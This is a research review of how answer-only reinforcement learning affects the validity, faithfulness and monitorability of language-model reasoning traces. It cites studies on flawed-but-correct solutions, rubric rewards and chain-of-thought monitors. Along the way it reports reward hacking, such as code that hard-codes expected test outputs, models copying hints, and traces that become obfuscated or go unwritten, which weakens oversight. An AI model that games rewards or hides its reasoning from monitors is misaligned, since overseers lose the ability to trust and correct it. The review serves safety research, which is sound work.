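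Training may also exaggerate the model's initial preferences. Suppose each response has its own adjustable score, and the model samples responses in proportion to the exponential of their scores. The average update then raises a correct response's score in proportion to how often the model already gives that response. If a flawed derivation and a valid one both reach the right answer, but the flawed one makes up 40% of responses and the valid one 10%, the flawed one's score rises four times as fast.

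Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) found this kind of concentration in *Echo Chamber*. They trained models from scratch on known mixtures of data, and reinforcement learning repeatedly converged on one dominant output pattern from pre-training. Models of different sizes converged on different patterns, even when trained on the same data.

In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove that, under their assumptions, GRPO and two related algorithms put nearly all the probability for a question on a single strategy. They define a strategy as a group of responses that training strengthens or weakens together, so the favored strategy need not be valid.

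These results conflict on whether training preserves the base model's proportions or collapses onto one response. Dymetman suggests collapse is likely when a model cannot represent the ideal distribution exactly. In a small example with three correct outputs, one candidate model is correct 93% of the time and nearly keeps the original proportions. Another is correct 98% of the time but gives the same output 88% of the time. If the penalty is weak enough, the second model scores higher on the objective.

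The limit on response length during training can matter too. A careful derivation that exceeds it is cut off before reaching an answer and gets no reward, while a trace that jumps to a remembered result fits easily.

### Higher accuracy without better reasoning

The expected reward is the group mean from the theorem about GRPO:

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = va + (1-v)b.$$

The expected reward rises with $v$ at a rate of $a - b$ and with $b$ at a rate of $1 - v$. In the running example these rates are 0.6 and 0.5, so reaching right answers through bad reasoning more often raises the reward nearly as much as the same increase in how often the model reasons validly. If only a fifth of traces are valid, the rates are 0.6 and 0.8, so an increase in $b$ raises the reward more than the same increase in $v$.

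Suppose $b$ rises from 0.3 to 0.9 while $v$ stays at 0.5 and $a$ at 0.9. Accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, although half of the traces are still invalid. The invalid share of correct answers rises from 25% to 50%. Since $a$ and $b$ are now equal, valid traces no longer earn more reward on average than invalid ones.

How much this matters depends on how large $b$ can get. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) use the same decomposition but assume that valid traces almost always succeed and invalid ones rarely do. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.05, a model needs valid traces about 89% of the time to reach 90% accuracy, so accuracy would be a good guide to validity. But when the same team audited a base model, a judge found flaws in 26% of its correct responses, which suggests that correct answers from invalid traces are not always so rare.

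The answer reward also provides less and less training signal as accuracy rises, because a group whose answers are all correct teaches the model nothing. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) derives the probability that a group contains only right or only wrong answers. If each of $G$ independent responses is correct with probability $p$, it is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

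For groups of eight, this is about 2% at 60% accuracy, 51% at 92% and 85% at 98%.

*DAPO* (2025), which introduced the training recipe that Wen and colleagues reran, reports that the number of questions with all-correct groups keeps growing during training. To address this, it discards groups that are entirely right or entirely wrong and keeps sampling until the batch contains only mixed ones. Training then reaches the same performance faster, but the discarded groups are those in which trace quality is the only difference left to learn from.

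### How wrong reasoning reaches a right answer

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how this happens in Qwen3-4B-Base after training with an answer-only reward. They collected four responses to each of 170 questions from four mathematics benchmarks. Four annotators then looked for correct answers with unsound reasoning and sorted the flaws into six types.

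| Type of flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected operational preconditions | Dividing by $x$ without checking that it is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | Testing three cases and declaring a rule for all numbers | 21 |
| Miracle Steps | Writing the correct result after confused or unrelated steps | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assuming that the largest triangle is equilateral, which happens to be true | 18 |
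| Outcome irrelevance | Finding $x = -5$ instead of 5 when the question asks for $\lvert x \rvert$ | 15 |

Some types of flaw are much more serious than others. The most common is an omission for which a teacher might deduct a mark, while a Miracle Step leaves the answer unsupported. Any overall rate of flawed reasoning therefore depends on how strict the annotators are.

Some wrong methods reach the right answer because errors cancel out. In one question from the study, a process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the model has to find where it started. The model treated each of the three operations as a full round, so it reversed two rounds instead of six. Because two rounds return any point to its starting position, the model still got the right answer. With four rounds, the same mistake would have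 given (−7, 3) instead of the correct (−7, −1).

Guessing can also lead to a correct answer. When asked to find all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation, the model tried two pairs that failed and then tried $f(n) = n$ and $g(n) = 1$. It checked this pair only for $n = 1$ and then used a faulty calculation to argue that there were no others. The guess was right, but nearly all the difficulty of the question lay in the proof, which the model did not give.

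A model may also recall an answer from pre-training. To test this, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning and listed its 64 most likely answers. The list contained the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. It did so for 83% of problems whose solutions had Miracle Steps and 63% of those whose solutions had other flaws. Luck is a poor explanation, since 64 random guesses at an AIME answer would include the right one only about 6% of the time.

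The researchers consider memorisation a likely contributor but describe the link as correlational. Their annotators labelled only 21 Miracle Steps, so the comparison is rough. For one question whose answer is 809, the candidate answers also included 807, 808 and 810, which looks more like estimation than recall.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) offers other evidence of recall. Qwen2.5-Math models can become much more accurate even when their rewards are random or wrong, and the paper traces this to particular layers that switch the model from reasoning to memorised answers. However, it counts a question as leaked if the model gets it right only after training, so it partly assumes the memorisation it tries to explain.

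A correct answer can also come from computation that the model does not write down. Uesato and colleagues note that most of a model's reasoning may happen in its internal activations, so a gap in the trace may not mean that the model guessed. When Mang and colleagues tested OpenAI's o4-mini, its steps were often too brief for annotators to judge easily. The researchers suspect that this brevity raised the model's measured rate of flawed reasoning.

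Finally, the answer may contradict the trace. In the example from Jia and colleagues, the model derives −11 but boxes 10. Mang and colleagues describe a similar jump within a trace, where the model solves a wrong equation to get $x = -827$, then writes the correct value, $x = 73$, in the next step.

### How common flawed-but-correct responses are

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues found an early sign that accuracy could hide flawed reasoning. They compared two models that were about equally accurate. Among correct answers, the model trained on final answers appeared to have flawed reasoning more often than the model trained to imitate people.

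Another result from the same study complicates the case against answer labels. The researchers trained a reward model to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be correct. Its predictions agreed with human judgments of the steps 85% of the time, but with the answer labels it had learned from only 77% of the time. They then used this reward model to choose among responses from a model trained directly on answers. Of the chosen responses with correct answers, 12.4% still contained flawed reasoning. When they also used the reward model as the training reward, the figure fell to 5.5%. The answer labels evidently contained information about reasoning that rewarding answers directly did not use. The researchers suspect this depends on the subject, because a wrong step in mathematics seldom leads to the right answer.

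The gap between correct answers and correct reasoning can be much larger on harder problems. For *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), Jiaxing Guo, Wenjie Yang and colleagues built the MathOlympiadEval dataset from competition problems and the solutions that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B gave to them. Both models were trained largely with outcome rewards. Mathematics graduates with competition experience checked the reasoning, and each annotation went through three rounds of review.

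| Source of problems | Problems | Correct answers | Sound reasoning among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Mathematical Olympiad, preliminary contest | 59 | 52 | 53.8% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | 31 | 13 | 0% |
| OpenMathReasoning | 56 | 52 | 57.7% |
| All | 146 | 117 | 49.6% |

Overall, 80.1% of the answers were correct, but only 39.7% of the solutions had sound reasoning. The annotators classified 34.1% of the flawed solutions as guesses and 59.8% as logical fallacies. Many IMO problems have short answers that a solver can guess from small cases, and proving the answer is most of the work, which makes the IMO result less surprising.

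The standard was also strict, since a single unjustified step made a solution unsound. The study did not examine the same models before reinforcement learning, so it cannot show whether answer rewards caused the flaws.

More capable models make fewer of these errors, judging by a small test of models available in September 2025. Mang and colleagues chose 32 questions on which every correct answer from their 4-billion-parameter model had relied on flawed reasoning. GPT-5 answered 29 correctly, four with flawed reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 27 correctly, eight with flawed reasoning, and o4-mini answered 25 correctly, 12 with flawed reasoning. The researchers chose these questions because they invite bad reasoning, so the rates of flawed reasoning would probably be lower on ordinary questions.

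### Training with a rubric

If the answer reward is incomplete, one remedy is to score the whole solution. Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a ten-point marking scheme for each training problem. The schemes accept any sound method but require, for example, that a solution check its conditions and justify each conclusion. Gemini then marked a large set of solutions, and the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model, which they call the Rubric Reward Model, to predict the marks. Given a problem, its marking scheme and a solution, the model writes an analysis and gives a score from 0 to 10.

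The team then trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice with the same settings, once with the answer reward and once with the rubric score. They measured Verified Pass@1024, the chance that at least one of 1,024 responses has both a correct answer and reasoning that passes Gemini's check. On AIME 2024, it was 26.7% with the answer reward and 62.6% with the rubric. Miracle Steps fell from 175 with the answer reward to 50 with the rubric. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer solutions with more opportunities for error.

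These results are impressive, but Gemini wrote the marking schemes, supplied the training marks and judged the final solutions. The researchers checked its judgments against human labels and found no sign that it favoured the rubric-trained model, but the improvement appears smaller in those labels. Annotators found flaws in 38% of the answer-trained model's solutions with correct answers (152 of 403) and 33% of the rubric-trained model's (153 of 457). The rubric-trained model produced 304 sound solutions, compared with 251 for the answer-trained model, but largely because it got more answers right.

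The experiment therefore shows that scoring the reasoning can improve accuracy as well as validity. It does not show how much of the benefit comes from the rubrics, because the researchers could not afford to compare rubric-based scoring with direct scoring by Gemini.

### Whether a flawed trace matters if the answer is right

People use models for many questions that have no reliable and complete measure of success, and they use traces for more than getting an answer. A flawed trace may matter little to someone who wants only an answer that a program can check, since they need not read the trace. Uesato and colleagues largely agree, and recommend outcome feedback wherever such a measure exists.

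When there is no answer key, the reasoning may be the only thing a user can check. Uesato and colleagues let their systems decline the 30% of questions on which a reward model was least confident. The error rate on the remaining questions fell about fivefold for the model that had imitated human solutions, but only threefold for the model trained on answers. The researchers suggest that sounder steps made it easier to tell which answers to trust, though they did not test this explanation.

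When a model is asked for a proof, the reasoning is what it has to produce. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers often wrote invalid proofs and judged other proofs valid despite obvious errors. An earlier report from their team at DeepSeek had listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. This time the team trained a verifier to score proofs and used the scores to train a proof-writing model. With a large amount of computation, the resulting model solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025.

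Shao and colleagues then ran into the same problem with the verifier. It was rewarded for predicting the score that experts had given a proof, so it could receive the full reward while reporting errors that did not exist. The team added a second model to check the verifier's criticisms and included its judgment in the reward. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores did not change. The second model also supplied the quality ratings, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but the example shows that reasoning can change without a change in accuracy.

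Answer correctness is also insufficient for an auditor who reads traces to find out how a model behaves. Code can pass its tests because the model hard-coded the expected outputs, and the auditor can't detect this from the test results alone. For this purpose, the trace has to be faithful as well as valid. Whether rewarding traces helps or harms faithfulness is a separate dispute.

In teaching, a flawed explanation can do harm even when the answer is right. Uesato and colleagues give an example in which a model solving a word problem about face masks states that "there are 2 days in a day" and still gets the correct total of 12. A tutoring system can easily filter out solutions with wrong answers, but that filter would not catch this one.

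Flawed traces can also spread when developers use them to train other models. Jiaxing Guo and colleagues raise this concern about OpenMathReasoning, a collection of solutions for supervised fine-tuning. They write that 57.7% of the traces in their sample are flawed, but their results table gives 57.7% as the share of correct answers that have sound reasoning, which would make the flawed share 42.3%. Either figure would be high for material that a model learns to imitate.

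Another system may use the trace directly. In *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), one model writes a plan and a second, fixed model uses it to produce the solution. The plan earns credit only if it is well reasoned and useful to the second model.

In the last case, a shortcut fails on a new problem, as the reflection method would with four rounds. Here the user does get wrong answers. But a more varied set of training questions could expose the shortcut without supervising traces, so this case is a weaker argument for rewarding reasoning than the others.

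### Silence about traces and damage to them

An answer reward does not distinguish between good and bad traces that reach correct answers. This follows almost directly from the definition of the reward, and it is a much weaker claim than saying that training on answers makes traces worse. Traces can still improve under such a reward, as they did in the run by Wen and colleagues, because valid reasoning may become more common if it produces correct answers more often.

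Testing the strong claim requires measuring the same model before and after training. Uesato and colleagues did this with the model that had been trained to imitate human solutions. Further training on answers reduced its final-answer error from 22.3% to 20.2%, while the share of correct answers with flawed traces rose from 11.4% to 12.1%. That increase was not statistically significant, so it offers little support for the strong claim.

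They also expected answer rewards to suit mathematics, since bad steps usually lead to a wrong answer. By contrast, if the reward were a user's reported satisfaction, a model could raise it by manipulating the user, so training on the outcome could make the process worse.

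## The view that written reasoning should be left unrewarded

People who oppose rewarding written reasoning agree that an answer reward ignores the quality of the trace, but they see this as an advantage. Rewarding the trace trains the model to write a certain kind of text, but the computation that produces the answer can stay the same. They argue that a trace is better evidence of how a model works if the model was never rewarded for how its reasoning looks. They care most about faithfulness and would accept some invalid traces to protect it.

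### How a reward can change the text but not the computation

Suppose a model answers from memory that 16/64 is 1/4, whatever it writes first. In a group of eight responses, four traces consist of "I remember that this is 1/4" and the other four divide both numbers by 16. All eight answers are correct, so an answer-only reward gives every response an advantage of zero.

If a judge adds a score of 1 for a complete derivation and 0 for anything else, the rewards become 2 and 1, so the four derivations have an advantage of +1 and the four statements about memory have −1. After enough updates, the model might always write out the division and still take its answer from memory.

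Every trace would then be valid, but the share that are faithful would fall from half to none. Practice at writing the division could instead teach the model to use it. The judge's score is the same in both cases, so a rising score doesn't show which has happened.

### Why an unrewarded trace might be informative

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, sets out this case. It compares a reasoning model's trace to the model's activations, the numbers a network computes internally. Answer-only training shapes both only through their contribution to a correct answer, so a trace may contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as an intention to misbehave. OpenAI made a similar argument in December 2025, comparing the trace to a person's private thoughts.

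This makes it possible to use a monitor, an automated system that reads traces and flags suspicious ones. Monitorability is how well such a system can identify what a model is doing or is about to do.

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect traces to be monitorable. The first is necessity. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, information moves up through a fixed number of layers as the model produces each token. A result from a late layer can reach an early one only if the model writes it down as a token, so any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps must pass through the trace. The second is propensity, the tendency of models to write out their reasoning even when they don't have to. This reason is weaker because training could remove the habit without making the model less capable.

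Simplifying 16/64 takes so little computation that a model can do it without a written trace, so the trace is informative only if the model habitually writes out its reasoning. A model might need a trace to plan a long and complicated deception. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that even then the trace might contain only the harmless part of the reasoning, and that some harmful actions need little reasoning.

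### What developers say they do

OpenAI has stated its policy most explicitly. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that the company has tried not to supervise the reasoning process since o1-preview, its first reasoning model. OpenAI hid that model's traces from users mainly to avoid later pressure to supervise them, and also to stop others from training on them. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* gives the policy some experimental support. It reports that optimising reasoning text against a monitor can make the text less informative. DeepSeek, by contrast, rewarded R1's traces for staying in one language and for safety.

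Companies have also broken this rule by accident. OpenAI found that some of the models it used to score responses during training had access to the traces. This affected 1.5% of trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to Redwood Research's review of *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error at Anthropic exposed about 8% of traces to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

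OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, and the Redwood reviewer mostly agreed, estimating that the company's evidence removed 80% of the concern the incident had raised. The remaining doubt is about rare effects. If access to the traces changed the score of one in a thousand of the affected GPT-5.4 trajectories, that would be about 15 in every million trajectories overall. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) OpenAI's checks could miss an effect that small, but a very large training run might include enough of these cases to change what the model writes. The incidents are therefore weak evidence that rewarding traces is safe.

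Even a developer that never rewards traces may find them less useful over time. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on them is diminishing, for three reasons. Models now mix reasoning with messages and tool use, which developers do have to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any of it down. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) reports that safety researchers also think OpenAI's Astra model reasons less in visible text.

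Some of this evidence has changed quickly. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models struggled to control their traces and had less control after more post-training. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase this control. It also found that base models that predict text better tend to reason better without a trace. Both abilities can increase even when the written reasoning is unrewarded. They are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but OpenAI concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their traces.

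### When accuracy rose and consistency fell

Leaving traces unrewarded is also less attractive if the answer reward itself damages them. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (Zhao, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports such damage in vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input. The paper uses "faithfulness" to mean consistency between the trace and the answer.

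The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using GRPO with eight responses per question. A response earned 0.1 for using the right format, or 1 if its answer was also correct. They compared three data mixtures:

- 32,000 spatial reasoning questions from a dataset called SAT2 and 15,000 counting questions from Pixmo-Count
- the same questions plus 2,100 geometry problems from Geometry3K
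- all of these, with hints added to 40% of the spatial and counting prompts

A hint was either a caption or an opening line of reasoning, and it pointed to either the right or the wrong answer. Each of the four combinations appeared 10% of the time. Zhao and colleagues included correct hints so that the model could not succeed by distrusting every hint.

They tested the models on five benchmarks of counting and spatial relations and used another model, Qwen3-32B, to judge consistency. When they compared Qwen3-32B with two other judges on outputs from existing open models, all three agreed in 89% to 94% of cases, depending on the benchmark. In one inconsistent response, to a question about how many curtains a picture showed, the trace counted one curtain, but the model chose the correct option, two.

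Accuracy rose during training with all three data mixtures, but on ordinary questions the share of responses that were both correct and consistent generally fell. Adding geometry problems improved accuracy on most benchmarks, and adding hints made the model much less vulnerable to misleading captions, but neither stopped the decline. The study reports these trends as curves without summary percentages. Results varied greatly between random seeds, sometimes more than between data mixtures, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

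Zhao and colleagues then gave credit for a correct answer only if Qwen3 judged the trace consistent with it. The outcome depended on the setting:

| Reward and training data | Consistency | Response to misleading text |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only, no hints | Fell behind accuracy | Misleading captions caused large drops in accuracy |
| Answer only, with hints | Still fell behind accuracy | Accuracy with misleading captions came close to normal |
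| Correct and consistent | Kept pace with accuracy | The model relied too heavily on the misleading text |
| Correct and consistent, with hints | Training was unstable and often collapsed | The model copied the hint |

In one test, a picture showed carrot sticks, but its caption called them celery. The model trained with hints and the answer reward wrote its own description of the scene and answered "carrot sticks". The model trained with hints and the consistency requirement repeated the caption in its trace and gave the matching wrong answer, "celery sticks".

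Zhao and colleagues suggest that correct hints made copying too rewarding. Suppose a model that examines the picture is right 70% of the time, and its trace is consistent with its answer in 65% of those correct responses. Half of the hints are right, so copying them gets an average reward of 0.50. With an answer-only reward, examining the picture is better because it gets 0.70. If the reward also requires consistency, examining the picture gets only 0.70 × 0.65, or about 0.46, while copying still gets 0.50 because a copied trace always matches its answer. The model would do best to examine the picture and write a matching trace, but it may settle on copying before it learns to do so.

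Another result from the study supports the concern that rewarding reasoning may not affect the computation that produces the answer. ViGoRL-Spatial, an existing model based on the same Qwen model, was trained with rewards that tie its reasoning to locations in the image. Yet when the researchers suppressed its reasoning, its accuracy rose by between 1 and 5 percentage points on all five benchmarks, so its answers evidently didn't depend much on that reasoning. Results for other models were mixed, and some became less accurate on certain benchmarks without their reasoning.

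A defender of unrewarded traces could also see the curtain response as useful, since the contradiction is a sign that the answer did not come from the written count. A consistency reward would remove that sign, and a model could get the reward by fitting its trace to an answer it had already reached. But if contradictions become common, the traces are poor evidence of how the model reaches its answers, even though they were never rewarded.

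### Replies from those who would supervise traces

Supporters of trajectory supervision can reply that checking whether a step is true is very different from penalising what a model discloses. If a model writes that it plans to hard-code the expected outputs of a coding test, that statement may well be true, so a truth check would not penalise it. A penalty for suspicious reasoning would discourage the model from writing it. Korbak and colleagues group rewards for valid steps with rewards for short, inoffensive or well-styled traces, although the two kinds could affect disclosure quite differently.

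The distinction is harder to maintain for validity, which requires completeness as well as truth. "I remember that this is 1/4" may be true, but it does not establish the answer. A judge that requires a full derivation will mark it down, which discourages honest accounts of how the model reached its answer. Penalising false steps but not admitted gaps could avoid this, though a model might still learn to exploit the process reward model.

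A second reply is that leaving traces unrewarded removes only one kind of pressure on them, because answer rewards shape traces too. The same parameters produce the trace and the final output, so training a model to avoid something in its output can also make it rarer in the trace. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* tests for this spillover by penalising only the output. Korbak and colleagues also warn that extensive training on outcomes could make traces drift away from readable language. They describe a less direct effect, in which developers who use traces to find and fix flaws in their training tasks gradually select for models whose traces reveal fewer flaws.

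Results from Uesato and colleagues tentatively suggest that developers may also be able to improve traces before reinforcement learning begins by having the model imitate good examples. Yu and colleagues test fine-tuning on expert traces against a stricter standard of sufficiency. Imitation is compatible with leaving traces unrewarded, but it still trains what the model writes in them. A commenter on Redwood Research's review worries that it might teach a model that its reasoning should look nice. The reviewer adds that models trained on earlier models' outputs could inherit uninformative traces.

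*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) challenges the rule more directly by rewarding traces for being informative about the model's own output. Informativeness is measured by mutual information, the amount by which knowing the trace reduces uncertainty about the output. The method needs neither labels nor a monitor. It improved monitorability in all three models whose traces the researchers had made less monitorable, and it made traces more consistent with outputs across their experiments. In models with undamaged traces, it also made the trace more relevant to the final answer. These results count against banning all rewards that depend on the trace. However, a trace can predict an output without giving the real reason for it, so the method does not guarantee faithfulness.

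Korbak and colleagues do not call for a ban on process supervision. They accept that a developer might reasonably give up a little monitorability for a dramatic improvement in alignment, and they consider it plausible, though far from clear, that some process supervision could produce such an improvement.

### Observations that would favour each side

Researchers could test this view directly by training two copies of a model to the same accuracy, one rewarded only for correct answers and the other also rewarded for correct steps. They could then add hints to new questions and select the cases where a hint changed the answer. If the second copy's traces mentioned the hint less often in those cases, the result would favour leaving traces unrewarded, even if their steps were more often correct. If they mentioned the hint at least as often and contained fewer errors, the case against rewarding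 correct steps would be much weaker.

How answer rewards affect traces over long training matters just as much. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning at the scale it then used did not appear to reduce monitorability much. If that remained true at much larger scales, developers would have good reason to leave traces unrewarded. They would have less to lose by supervising traces if answer rewards alone made them less informative, just as traces became less consistent in the vision-language runs. Both positions would be weaker for models that can solve hard tasks without a trace, because neither rewarding the text nor leaving it unrewarded would make the answer depend on it.

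## Whether answer-only training improves or degrades reasoning

Several groups have measured how traces change under answer-only training, and their results conflict. Wen and colleagues saw CoT-Pass@K and the share of valid traces rise, while Zhao and colleagues saw consistency fall behind accuracy in vision-language models. In the broadest before-and-after comparison on text, published at ICML in 2026, Yu and colleagues trained a model on 40 tasks, one at a time. They measured whether its answers depended on its traces and whether a reader could recover the answers from the traces.

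### Measuring causal importance and sufficiency

To measure the causal importance of reasoning (CIR), Yu and colleagues cut the trace short and make the model answer early. Let $p_k$ be the probability the model gives its answer after reading the question and the first $k$ tokens of the trace, and let $p_T$ be the probability after all $T$ tokens. CIR is the average distance between the two:

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(p_k) \,\|\, \mathrm{Bern}(p_T)\big).$$

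Here $\mathrm{Bern}(p)$ is the distribution of an event that happens with probability $p$, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 0 if the two probabilities are equal and 1 if one probability is 0 and the other is 1.

Suppose a model writes a four-token trace before answering that 16/64 is 1/4. It gives this answer a probability of 0.2 after the first token, 0.2 after the second, 0.5 after the third and 0.9 after the fourth. The distances from the final value are about 0.40, 0.40, 0.15 and 0, so CIR is about 0.24. If the probability were already 0.85 after the first token and 0.9 from then on, CIR would be about 0.001, even if the trace were identical.

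Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) requires a second model, the verifier, for which the researchers used GPT-4o-mini. They delete any exact statement of the answer from the trace $t$, leaving $t'$. The verifier then follows the trace to an answer twice, first without the question ($\hat{y}_{\text{alone}}$) and then with it ($\hat{y}_{\text{question}}$). SR compares the two answers:

$$\text{SR} = \mathbf{1}\big[\,\hat{y}_{\text{alone}} = \hat{y}_{\text{question}}\,\big].$$

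The right-hand side equals 1 when the answers match and 0 when they differ.

A trace that divides 16 by 16 to get 1 and 64 by 16 to get 4 should lead the verifier to 1/4 with or without the question, so it scores 1. A trace that only recommends dividing both numbers by their greatest common factor scores 0 if the verifier needs the question to find the answer. If five of eight traces score 1, the average is 0.625. Scores from GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini were almost perfectly correlated, so the choice of verifier made little difference.

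### Results on 40 tasks

The tasks came from ReasoningGym, a collection of problems with automatic answer checks, and included geometry, equations, matrix rotation and small sudoku puzzles. Yu and colleagues mostly chose tasks that Qwen2.5-3B, an instruction-tuned model with 3 billion parameters, could solve some of the time. They then trained it on 20,000 examples of each task using GRPO.

CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. By the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so cutting the trace short barely changed the model's answer on those tasks. The results show that a model can become more accurate while its traces become less important to its answers or less informative to a reader. Neither measure fell on a majority of tasks, so this is not evidence that answer rewards usually damage traces.

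SR and CIR both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. SR fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller accuracy gains. Across all 40 tasks, accuracy gains correlated with SR gains (rank correlation 0.57), but their correlation with CIR gains was only 0.17 and not statistically significant.

The researchers also found that Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.2-3B scored low on many tasks, although Qwen2.5-7B ended with higher SR on more of them. On futoshiki, a number puzzle, the Llama model's entire trace became "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its prompt.

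Results were better on difficult mathematics. When Yu and colleagues trained on the hardest level of the MATH dataset, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Accuracy rose by only 45 points, so the 50-point mark seen in the ReasoningGym results is not a general threshold.

### Training the model to answer directly

Yu and colleagues suspected that the model could learn many of the tasks without useful written reasoning. They therefore trained new copies to answer immediately and kept the other training settings the same.

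On tasks where CIR and SR both ended below 0.15, the models trained to reason were on average 5.3 percentage points less accurate than those trained to answer directly. On tasks where at least one of the scores ended high, they were 18 points more accurate. This comparison is the study's best evidence that low scores identify traces the model did not need, because it relies on accuracy alone and would hold even if the two metrics were poorly designed.

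However, it compares two trained models and does not show how either one reached a particular answer. It also does not show that written steps could never help on the low-scoring tasks, since a model that never learned to write useful steps would give the same result.

### What the two metrics miss

CIR depends on where in the trace the model settles on its answer. If the answer's probability jumps from 0.2 to 0.9 a tenth of the way through, CIR is about 0.04, compared with about 0.36 if the jump comes nine tenths of the way through. A model that works out the answer early and spends the rest of the trace checking it will therefore get a low score, even if it needed the early steps. The distance is also symmetric, so a trace that lowers the answer's probability counts as much as one that raises it.

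Cutting a trace changes its format as well as its content. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that choose between acting and abstaining, reports that the effects of altering traces came mainly from the reasoning's format, not its content. Repeated runs with the same accuracy reward also differed more from each other than runs with different rewards. Small changes in CIR on a single task may therefore mean little.

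Yu and colleagues acknowledge that SR is lenient. A trace can pass without every necessary step, and one that only repeats the question could pass too. Under the formula, a trace could also pass if it is so vague that the verifier finds no answer either time.

Neither metric measures validity. The digit-cancelling trace would pass the SR test, because a verifier that follows the trace's false rule gets 1/4 with or without the question. Both metrics roughly doubled in Yu and colleagues' MATH run, but their own example from that run also reaches a correct answer through flawed reasoning. The question asks for the area of the region where $y \ge |x|$ and $y \le 3 - |x|$, which is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5). The trained model describes a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), two of which lie outside the region. The answer is correct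 because the triangle and the square both have an area of 4.5.

### Whether traces mention a hint

A trace can score well on both metrics and still leave out something that influenced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested for such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They put hints about the answer into prompts and measured faithfulness by how often models that used a hint mentioned it in their traces. For reasoning models, the rate was often below 20%. Outcome-based training improved faithfulness at first, but the gains levelled off.

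In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) examined when such early gains occur. They trained Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had both already learned to write long traces, for 800 steps with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers and formatting. They used a third model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, to monitor the traces for signs that a hint had affected the answer.

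The score is the share of influenced responses the monitor catches multiplied by the share of other responses it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 75% gets 0.60, while one that flags responses by tossing a coin gets about 0.25. The table gives the average change across the two models on science, code and general knowledge questions.

| Training data | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
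|---|---|---|
| All types combined | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

The slowdown matches the earlier finding, but the method probably exaggerates it. The early figure is the highest score in the first 300 steps, which may be partly luck, and later scores have to beat it. The differences between types of data matter more. Training on science data slightly lowered Qwen3-4B's score on science questions, so training does not always produce an early gain.

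Xiong and colleagues also looked at attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on different parts of the text. As the monitor's score rose, the answer tended to draw less on the trace and more on the prompt. They warn that attention does not prove what caused an answer. In a more direct test, they changed the conclusion of a trace and checked whether the answer changed to match. The results agreed closely with the monitor's score on most tasks for Qwen3-4B, but the agreement varied for the smaller model. Training may therefore make a hint's influence easier to detect without making the answer depend more on the written steps.

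### Comparisons between released models

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, reach a more favourable conclusion about reinforcement learning. They tested 16 models on up to six tasks by deleting one sentence at a time from a model's written reasoning and asking for the answer again. They define step necessity as the share of deletions that change the answer. They call reasoning faithful if many steps are necessary and few are enough on their own to recover the answer.

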